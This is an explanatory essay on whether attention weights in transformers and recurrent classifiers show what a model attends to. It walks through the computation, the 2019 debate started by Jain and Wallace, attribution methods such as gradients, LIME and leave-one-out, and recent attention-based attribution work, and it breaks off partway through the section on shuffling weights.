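# Whether attention weights show what a transformer is attending to

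## What is an attention weight, and why is it read as a sign of what the model attends to?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It turns a text into a row of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and updates them layer by layer, then uses the final vectors to make a prediction, such as the next word. Words affect one another through an operation called attention. For each position in the text, this operation computes a set of attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The weights determine how large a share each position contributes to a weighted sum. Anyone with access to the model can print these weights and draw them as a heatmap, and many people read the heatmap as showing what the model attends to. Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019.

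The name "attention" is part of the difficulty. Psychologists use the word to mean, roughly, that a person processes some things at the expense of others. In a transformer, attention is a few lines of matrix arithmetic. This arithmetic might do something similar, but the shared word is not evidence that it does.

### How a transformer computes the weights

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each one a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for translation, with six layers to process the source sentence, six more to produce the translation, and vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position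 separately. A residual connection adds each step's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it (the original design then rescales the sum). So the vector at the position of "cat" still includes a contribution from the original "cat" vector several layers later, whatever attention has added.

Inside the attention step, three learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query of one position and the key of another set the weight between them, and the value is what the second position passes on. Stack the queries, keys and values of all positions as the rows of Q, K and V, write d for the length of a query or key, and the whole operation is

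$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. For each row of scores, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1.

One query is enough to see this by hand. Suppose the text is "the cat slept" and the query comes from "slept". Let d be 4 and the query (1, 1, 1, 1), with these keys:

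| Position | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| the | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. If the values are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "slept" and (1, 1) for "the", the weighted sum is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), which comes to (0.755, 0.335). After one more matrix multiplication, the residual connection adds the result to the vector for "slept".

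A weight is a share, so it depends on the scores of the other words too. If the sentence gains a second word whose key also scores 2, the weight on "cat" drops from 0.665 to 0.399, although nothing about "cat" or the query has changed. Softmax also never returns exactly zero, so every position the query can attend to gets some weight, whether or not it is useful. The contrast between the dark and light cells of a heatmap depends partly on the scaling. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make softmax's gradients almost vanish. Without that division, the three matches in the example would get weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

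Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, with separate matrices, and researchers call each one a head. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer. BERT, a much-studied language model from Google, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so for a passage of 128 tokens it computes 128 × 128 × 144 weights, about 2.4 million. A statement that BERT puts a weight of 0.6 on some word is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer, the head and the position whose query produced the weight. Measuring the weight on a word also requires a convention, because BERT's tokeniser splits some words into pieces. It split about 8% of the words examined in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which summed the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them.

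### One set of weights on top, or weights in every layer

Attention is older than the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added it to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. Earlier translation networks of this kind had to compress the whole source sentence into a single vector. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. They also introduced the vocabulary of attention, writing that the weight reflects a source vector's importance for the next word and that "The decoder decides parts of the source sentence to pay attention to."

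*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), the paper that set off the dispute, mostly tested this older arrangement. In its film-review task, a recurrent network reads the review forwards and backwards and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then computes one weight per word. The weighted sum of the vectors goes straight to the layer that outputs "positive" or "negative", and that layer receives nothing else. The reviews average 179 words, so a review of average length has a single list of 179 weights.

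It is hard to think of a setting where weights are easier to interpret, but even here the network mixes information from different words before attention begins. Bahdanau and colleagues state that each of their source vectors contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its own position. A large weight on the position of "waste" is therefore a weight on a contextual representation, a vector that may also carry a good deal of information about "what a" and "of time".

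The same problem recurs at every layer of a transformer. Each layer applies self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. *The Origin of Self-Attention* (2025) describes each layer as one hop, so with two layers, information from one word can reach another through a third. The residual connection also carries information forward without using the attention weights. Unlike in the film-review classifier, then, no single list of weights connects the input words to the output.

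Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (*LLMs Explain't*, 2026) tracked vectors through the layers of transformer language models and found that they quickly became mixtures of several positions. By the middle layers, a vector had lost much of its similarity to the word that started at its position. They conclude that a deep-layer weight cannot count as a relation between two words. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their measurement, since a vector can move far from its starting point while the original word remains recoverable from it. But the finding is a good reason to describe weights after the first layer as weights on positions rather than on words.

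Because the two arrangements differ, early results from recurrent networks, whichever side they favour, need further argument before they apply to a transformer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate had mostly featured simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) makes much the same complaint about models that generate text word by word.

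Many recent models compute softmax attention weights in only some of their layers. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies 101 entries, of which 22 use linear-attention or recurrent layers, most of them alongside ordinary attention. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), only 12 of that model's 48 layers compute softmax weights, and the other 36 accumulate the earlier text in a fixed-size state. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports the same proportion, 6 of 24 layers, for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 24 attention layers out of 93 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in those layers a separate component first selects at most 2,048 tokens. A complete set of heatmaps for any of these three models would cover about a quarter of its layers.

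### Why the heatmaps persuaded people

The first attention heatmaps came from translation, which suits them unusually well because anyone who knows both languages can check them quickly. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted English words against the French words their network produced. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, but it left the diagonal where the order differs. For example, the strong weights ran in reverse order for "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the network put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. Heatmaps can also be compared with reference alignments, which show the correct word matches and which *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed next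 to its heatmaps. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial that reviews the later comparisons, concludes that attention captures alignment only imperfectly.

Vaswani and colleagues carried the practice over to the transformer. They suggested that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they gave examples in an appendix. In one, many heads in the fifth layer connect "making" with the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads concentrate their weights sharply on the words that "its" seems to refer to. They offered these as illustrations and did not count how often such patterns appear.

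For each head in BERT and each word in a set of Wall Street Journal sentences, Clark and colleagues took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of the word's grammatical partner. They then checked these predictions against linguists' annotations. Their baseline always predicted the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

| Relation | Best single head (% correct) | Fixed-distance rule (% correct) |
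|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, picking a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. A rule that matches the main word of each phrase was correct 52% of the time, and a more elaborate set of rules 69%. These results were striking because nobody had taught BERT any grammar. It was trained only to fill in hidden words and predict whether one passage follows another.

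The results in the bottom rows of the table are weaker. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim that individual heads capture sentence structure as a whole. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, also reports that no single head holds the complete syntactic tree. The larger limitation is that the test only compares weights with annotations, so it can show that some heads track grammar very well, but not whether BERT's predictions depend on those heads.

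People also read attention weights this way partly because it is convenient. The model already computes the weights, so a heatmap takes almost no extra work. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that people now often treat attention as a visualisation aid and no longer as a definitive explanation. Attention also gives an explicit map from token to token, whereas the state of a recurrent network is an unreadable list of numbers. Kadem and Zheng (2026) say in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this map looks similar to the way people read.

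Many of the maps are simple. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's weights from the text alone. The best program for each head had an average overlap with the real weights of 69% for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 79% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, where 100% is a perfect match. But simple patterns need not be meaningful. A substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads fit programs that put most of the weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is.

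Abdelhalim and colleagues suggest that people may see grammar in heatmaps too readily. When they shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the scores, the heatmaps still appeared linguistically structured. They report no figures for this, so it is hard to know how strong the effect was. The finding only slightly weakens the better results in the table above, which rest on annotated sentences and a baseline rather than on visual impressions. But it does count against treating an arc between two related words in a visualisation tool as sufficient evidence.

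### What "the model attends to this word" can mean

Jain and Wallace begin with a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier scores the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the attention heatmap highlights "waste". Saying that the model attended to "waste" could mean at least three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

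The most modest claim is that the position of "waste" received a large weight. This is a claim about a number inside the computation, so anyone can check it by printing the number. In a transformer, they also need to specify the head, the layer and the query.

Most people who present a heatmap also mean that "waste" influenced the output, so that the score would have been different if the word had been absent or the model had not used it. Jain and Wallace point out that the literature tended to assume this without testing it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), replying in *Attention is not not Explanation*, agree that the question is whether large weights on some inputs lead the model to its prediction, and that earlier work had left it largely unanswered. Influence is causal, so establishing it requires changing something and seeing what happens to the output, whereas a heatmap only records an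 unaltered run.

A word can receive a large attention weight and still have little influence on the output, because later layers may make little use of what the head passes on. Some positions, known as attention sinks, receive large weights while contributing little content. A word can also influence the output when the head being examined gives it almost no weight, either through another head or through the residual connection, which carries the word's vector forward regardless of the weights.

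The remaining claim is that "waste" had processing priority, meaning an advantage over the other words in how the model processed it and in its effect on behaviour. This is closest to what we mean when we say that a person attends to something. *Attention is all they need* (2024), a paper on the concept in cognitive science, traces two versions of the idea. In one, from the 1980s, attention is selective because an agent has to keep a course of action coherent. In the other, by the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan, attention emerges from many neural mechanisms that together resolve a competition "for visual processing and control of behaviour".

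Priority is comparative, so showing that a word influences the output does not show that the model gives it priority over other words. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" should flip the predicted sentiment, and so should replacing "good" with "bad", but this doesn't show which word, if either, the model favoured. Softmax makes positions compete for a fixed total weight, which resembles competition for limited capacity. But each competition takes place within one query of one head, and BERT runs 144 heads for every token. Whether these competitions together amount to anything like a competition for control of behaviour depends on the whole model.

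### Faithful and plausible explanations

Someone who offers a heatmap as an explanation of an output is making a claim about influence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to the decision, and they separate two standards for judging such claims. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

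The heatmap of the film review is very plausible because most people would also underline "waste". They would choose it because they know English and what bad reviews sound like, which doesn't tell them how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore set a strict rule that human judgement should have no part in testing faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

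They also reject a subtler test, which checks whether people make better decisions when they can see the explanations. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Mistaking a convincing explanation for an accurate one can do real harm when the stakes are higher. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons for it.

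On this view, the grammar results are the wrong kind of evidence for the claim about influence, because they show only that some heads match linguists' annotations, and so match what people expect. It is therefore a mistake to cite those heads as proof that heatmaps explain predictions. This isn't a criticism of Clark and colleagues, who were asking what BERT had learned about language, not why it gave a particular output.

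Wiegreffe and Pinter point to definitions under which an explanation need only be a plausible reconstruction of a decision. A heatmap may meet those definitions, but someone would have to test it on people. Anyone who wants to debug a model or contest its decision needs a faithful explanation. Attention must still be shown to be faithful, even though it is part of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people had considered attention inherently interpretable, and they reply that such a label is itself a claim that needs checking.

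They also doubt that anyone will find a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so there will always be inputs where the two diverge. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. Even the degree of faithfulness is hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such measurements, describes faithfulness as an unsolved validation problem, because researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next. A study's conclusion about attention weights therefore depends partly on which proxy it uses.

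## Do attention weights agree with other measures of which inputs matter?

If the film-review classifier's large attention weight on "waste" means that the word influenced the verdict, other measures of influence should also rank it near the top. Two 2019 studies compared attention weights with such measures and found weak agreement in recurrent classifiers. How much this counts against attention depends on how reliable the other measures are, and in transformers they often contradict one another.

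### Gradients, leave-one-out and Kendall's tau

A word's gradient importance is the rate at which a network's output changes when the word's vector changes very slightly. The gradient has one number for each entry of the vector, and people combine these into a single score in different ways. Some take the overall size of the gradient. Others use gradient times input, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the word's vector and adds up the products.

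Gradient and gradient times input can rank words in opposite orders. Suppose the vectors of words A and B are single numbers, a = 0.1 and b = 2, and the output is 3a + b. The gradients are 3 and 1, so A ranks first. Gradient times input gives 0.3 and 2, so B ranks first. *The elephant in the interpretability room* calls the gradient "sensitivity" and gradient times input "saliency". A model can be very sensitive to the input at a position even if the word there contributed little to the output.

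Leave-one-out scores a word by how much the model's output changes when that word is removed from the text. It can miss important words when they are redundant. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either is enough for a negative verdict, removing only one barely changes the output, so both score about zero. Gradients have a similar weakness, because when a classifier is already nearly certain, small changes to the input barely affect its output, and even the words that made it certain can have small gradients. Integrated gradients is meant to reduce this problem by averaging the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

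To compare such scores with attention weights, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau, which considers only the order of the words. For every pair of words, one checks whether both lists rank the same word higher, and then computes

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If attention ranks four words as "waste, time, what, a" and the gradient ranks them as "waste, what, time, a", the rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs of words and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and reversed rankings give −1. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

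### Weak agreement in recurrent classifiers

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven text-classification tasks, on question answering over CNN articles and short artificial stories (bAbI), and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also varied the encoder, which produces the vectors that attention weighs. Their main encoder was the recurrent one from the film-review example. A much simpler one, which they called "average", processed each word's vector separately, so the vectors reaching attention held no information about neighbouring words. The table gives mean values of tau for some of the tasks, with a range where the value depended on the predicted class.

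| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, words kept separate | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.34 to 0.36 | 0.60 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.07 to 0.21 | 0.75 to 0.79 | 0.06 to 0.20 |
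| Diabetes (hospital discharge notes) | 0.40 to 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.45 |
| CNN (questions about articles) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| bAbI 2 (questions needing two facts) | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.31 to 0.33 | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

Across all the tasks, the correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 with an encoder that kept the words separate, and from −0.02 to 0.49 with the recurrent encoder. The most extreme result was on bAbI 2, where the attention and gradient rankings were essentially unrelated.

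The difference between the encoders suggests that attention weights disagree with other measures mainly because of contextualisation, although part of the difference follows from how the gradients were computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so that the score would show how much a word matters given the attention it gets. When words are encoded separately, each word can then affect the output only through its own position, and its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor specific to the word, so some agreement is bound to appear. A recurrent encoder spreads information about a word across many positions, and the word's gradient adds up contributions that pass through all of their weights. The leave-one-out scores, which do not hold the weights fixed, show the same pattern, with a tau about 0.375 higher on average when words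 are encoded separately. However, the models without a recurrent encoder were markedly worse at question answering, so the bAbI and CNN rows compare a competent model with a poor one.

Kendall's tau also exaggerates the problem if a reader only wants to know whether the highlighted words are the right ones. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which make 15,931 pairs. If attention and gradients agreed perfectly on the ten most important words and their order, but ranked the other 169 at random, tau would be only about 0.11. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add this kind of noise, but reply that it should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. That correlation was higher than attention's correlation with either measure by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, except on SNLI. This is a good argument that the result isn't all noise, but tau can't measure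 how often the most strongly highlighted words were wrong.

Attention agreed more closely with the other measures for positive cases in the diabetes notes and in a set of tweets about drug side effects, where certain terms nearly always indicate the positive class. Jain and Wallace argued that attention correlated poorly with several reasonable measures at once. They did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they conceded that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective.

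### Removing the vectors that attention weighs

Attention weights apply to contextual representations rather than to the words themselves, so they might rank those representations correctly even if they don't show which words matter. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this weaker claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran only the final classification step. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers. Some attended over representations of individual words, others over representations of whole sentences in their final attention layer.

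Serrano and Smith first compared removing the item with the largest weight to removing one picked at random. Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always had the bigger effect on the output probabilities, and when it did not, the two weights tended to be close. But the effects were often similar even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4. In the recurrent models that attended over sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84.2 to 89.6% of the test documents, depending on the dataset. For only about 8 to 12%, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not. They found this startling because documents in these datasets average between 4 and 16 sentences.

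This is less damaging than it sounds because, as they point out, a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to show its topic. A sentence can then contribute to the decision even if removing it wouldn't change the result, like "awful" in the review that also contains "dreadful".

The researchers then removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the model's decision changed. A ranking that puts the important items first should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one, one based on the gradient of the winning answer's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents on which the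 gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than the random one.

The test somewhat favours the gradient. An attention weight has no sign, so a sentence praising the acting in a hostile review can get a large weight even though it counts against the model's verdict, and removing it makes the model more confident. The gradient ranking places such a sentence near the bottom. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a large weight might mark influence towards any answer, not just the one the model chose. But people who show a heatmap usually mean that the dark parts are the reasons for the decision, and attention weights do fail when used that way.

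The encoder also affected these results. In recurrent models that attended over words, changing the decision often required removing most of the text, however the words were ranked. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder could only mix in a word's near neighbours, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith suspect that a recurrent encoder spreads the useful signal from a few words over many positions. If that is right, no short list of positions could explain these models' decisions, and the attention weights are only part of the problem. They concluded that attention noisily predicts importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

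### Do the other measures deserve more trust?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova asked why researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients don't just use the gradients. They noticed that research on attention as explanation was mostly about which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied reader was a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They saw no reason to use attention for that purpose. Input attribution methods, such as gradients, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and relevance propagation, normally cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle of it. They also rejected convenience as a reason to use attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

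Bastings and Filippova left room for attention in other roles, such as studying what individual heads do. Their argument is hard to fault as a description of what each method is meant to measure, but a method meant to measure the right quantity can still measure it inaccurately. They acknowledge this problem with erasure: a text with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is odd and not because the word was important.

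*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares attribution methods on six language models, warns that deletion tests also give different results depending on whether one masks tokens or replaces them, and that comparisons are fair only when the perturbation is the same.

The methods also disagree with one another, and more so in transformers. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared several of them on a recurrent classifier and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using five datasets. They included integrated gradients and LIME, which hides many random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a linear formula whose coefficients serve as the words' scores. For DistilBERT's attention, the paper used rollout, which combines the weights of all the layers.

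| Mean Kendall's tau | Recurrent classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attribution methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the recurrent classifier, the attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with attention, consistent with Jain and Wallace's findings. In DistilBERT, they agreed with attention slightly better than with one another, so rejecting attention there for correlating poorly with the other methods would mean rejecting those methods too. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement is not evidence of quality unless one of the rankings is known to be correct. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a similar trend outside language, with tentative evidence that attribution methods disagree more as models become more complex.

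The correlation studies are therefore fair evidence about the recurrent models they examined, where the other measures of which inputs matter roughly agreed with each other, but poor evidence about transformers. Attention weights could still be wrong, along with the other measures.

### Planting the right answer

One solution is to train a model whose reasons are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial examples to three ordinary datasets. In the simplest version, they inserted one of two made-up tokens into a text, and that token alone determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens appearing together, or on their order. To check that the models relied on the shortcut, they tested them on new texts containing it. Models trained with the extra examples scored close to 100%, while models trained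 on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The first group must have relied on the inserted tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens highest.

The table shows precision, the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that were planted ones, as a range over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. (The method took as many top tokens as the shortcut contained.)

| Method | BERT | Recurrent model |
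|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples, words replaced by an "unknown" token | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

For BERT, the size of the gradient worked very well, but averaging the entries of the same gradient worked poorly, because positive and negative values can cancel. Gradient times input was often the better choice for the recurrent model but failed on BERT. Small choices within a single method also mattered. In one of the two-token tests on BERT, LIME's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when it hid words with BERT's mask token instead of the "unknown" token.

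Bastings and colleagues also show how this can confuse developers. In a test of a BERT sentiment classifier on a sentence that mentions Eastwood, gradient size ranked "eastwood" as the most important token, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names to rate films could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

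The experiment supports a narrower claim for input attribution, that some of these methods are faithful for some models and one has to test which. The planted shortcuts are much cruder than most of what a model learns, though, and the results come from a single training run. Bastings and colleagues also did not test attention, so the table doesn't show how it would have ranked. *ContextCite* (2024) later used a different kind of planted evidence in larger models. Its method scores the sentences of a document by removing random subsets of them. When a maliciously inserted instruction had succeeded in changing the response, the method flagged it as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. This result supports using removal to measure influence, at least when one sentence dominates.

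### A single attention layer, worked out exactly

For a small enough transformer, one can derive the relation between the measures instead of estimating it. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, did this for a classifier with one attention layer. A special position at the start of the text supplies the query, and a final linear step turns the weighted sum into a score, positive or negative. Write αₜ for the weight on word t, vₜ for its value, w for the final step's weights (a row vector) and ṽ for the weighted sum of all the values. With a single head, the score is wṽ, and its gradient with respect to the vector that word t starts with is

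$$\nabla_t=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}w^{\top}+\frac{w\,(v_t-\tilde v)}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

Here W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query and d is its dimension. The first term in the brackets describes how a change in the word alters its value, and is the same for every word. The second describes how the change alters the word's attention weight, and grows as the word's value differs more from the head's weighted average of all the values.

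Because αₜ multiplies the whole expression, a word with almost no weight has almost no gradient, which explains why the two measures correlate at all. But the part in brackets differs between words, so the two measures can rank words differently. The gradient also depends on the final step, w, which the attention weights don't reflect.

LIME's scores turn out differently again. For long documents without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME score in this model is approximately

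$$\frac{3}{2}\,w\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_t^{\circ}v_t^{\circ}\right)$$

where the small circles mark the weight and value that an "unknown" token would have in the same place. So LIME compares what the word contributes with what its replacement would contribute. Suppose the replacement contributes nothing, and that "waste" has weight 0.3 and wv = −2, while "popular" has weight 0.5 and wv = 0.1. Attention puts "popular" first. The LIME scores are −0.9 for "waste" and 0.075 for "popular", which is much closer to what drives the verdict, and the minus sign shows the direction. If wv is zero, the word has no effect however large its weight. Lopardo and colleagues have a real example much like this, in which attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a text and all the other methods disagreed.

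Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME reveal more than the attention weights alone. The formulas for their model support this, because those for gradients and LIME both include the model's final step. It is less clear whether the conclusion holds for larger models. Their model has one layer, no residual connections and no feed-forward network, and they expect approximation errors to build up over many layers. They also trained a six-layer classifier. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME's scores and the average first-layer weights was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs. This suggests that the weights still carried information about the size of a word's effect, though the evidence comes from only one review.

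### Recent language models

Tests on newer models mostly define an input's influence by the effect of removing it. A sentence in a prompt matters if the model becomes less likely to produce the same response without it. This definition suits models that generate text, since there may be no predicted label to change. However, it takes a lot of computation, since a full set of leave-one-out scores for a 100-sentence document requires 101 runs of the model.

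*AttriBoT* (2024) tested ways to approximate the effect of removing text from the input of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, with less compute. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70B model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. On all three question-answering datasets, combinations of such approximations gave a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than summed attention weights or gradient size. On one dataset, the effect of removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time, so redundancy like that between "awful" and "dreadful" cannot have been very common there.

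Attention weights predict the effects of removing parts of the input much better in some models than in others. *ContextCite* averaged the weights over all heads and layers. This average nearly matched the paper's own removal-based scores for Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. A user who looked only at the heatmaps could not tell which kind of model they had.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that the averaging was at fault. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and states the distances of a kicker's three field goals. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on exactly those numbers, "27", "21" and "25", while two heads in other layers favour unrelated parts of the report. An average throws the useful head in with the useless ones. They therefore gave each head its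 own coefficient:

$$\text{score of a source}=\sum_{\text{heads}}\theta_{\text{head}}\times(\text{that head's weight on the source})$$

A source is a token or a sentence, and its weight is the sum of its tokens' weights, averaged over the words of the response. To find the coefficients θ, the method makes 32 versions of each of 2,000 examples, each with a random half of the text removed, and fits the scores to the resulting changes in the response's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. For a new text, the method only adds up weights that the model has already computed.

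The learned scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that need many removals for every new text. This held for two models answering questions or summarising documents, and for a third that reasons before it answers. The scores consistently beat both plain averages and the size of the gradient, the measure that had done so well on BERT. They did so even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averages failed. The coefficients learned from a general set of instructions also worked fairly well on specific tasks. Speed matters more here than it did for the short reviews of 2019. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found their method more than eight times as fast as a single backward pass, so the claim that gradients are nearly as fast to compute as attention no longer holds here.

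This is the best evidence so far that attention weights contain real information about influence, but it doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps are reliable. The weights became reliable only after tens of thousands of removals had shown which heads were informative, and someone who picks a head because its pattern looks sensible has no such check. The fitted scores also depend on removal being a good definition of influence.

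*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It records the mean attention weight that each head puts on a region of the image while the model writes a stretch of its reasoning, which gives 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It then trains a predictor to estimate from these numbers the effect of blocking attention to that region. The predictor learns only from cases where the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable when the model is wrong, which is when a developer would most want an explanation.

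## If very different weights give the same answer, can the weights explain it?

Comparing attention with gradients or leave-one-out is only informative if those measures are right. Jain and Wallace also made an argument that doesn't depend on them. If the film-review classifier gave its score of 0.01 because it put a large weight on "waste", moving that weight to other words should change the score. They moved it, and the score stayed at 0.01. The same happened for many texts in most of their tasks, and this is the result Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed.

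### Shuffling the weights

In the simpler of their two tests, Jain and Wallace ran the network on a text to get its attention weights. They then shuffled those weights randomly among the words, kept everything else fixed, including the words' vectors, and recomputed the output. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible answers. With two answers, this equals the size of the change in either answer's probability, so a move from 0.90 to 0.85 counts as 0.05.

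For the "waste" review, the median change was 0.006. Shuffling the weights made little difference for many texts with a large top weight. A heatmap with one very dark word suggests that the answer depends on that word, so shuffling would be expected to change the answer most when the top weight is very large.

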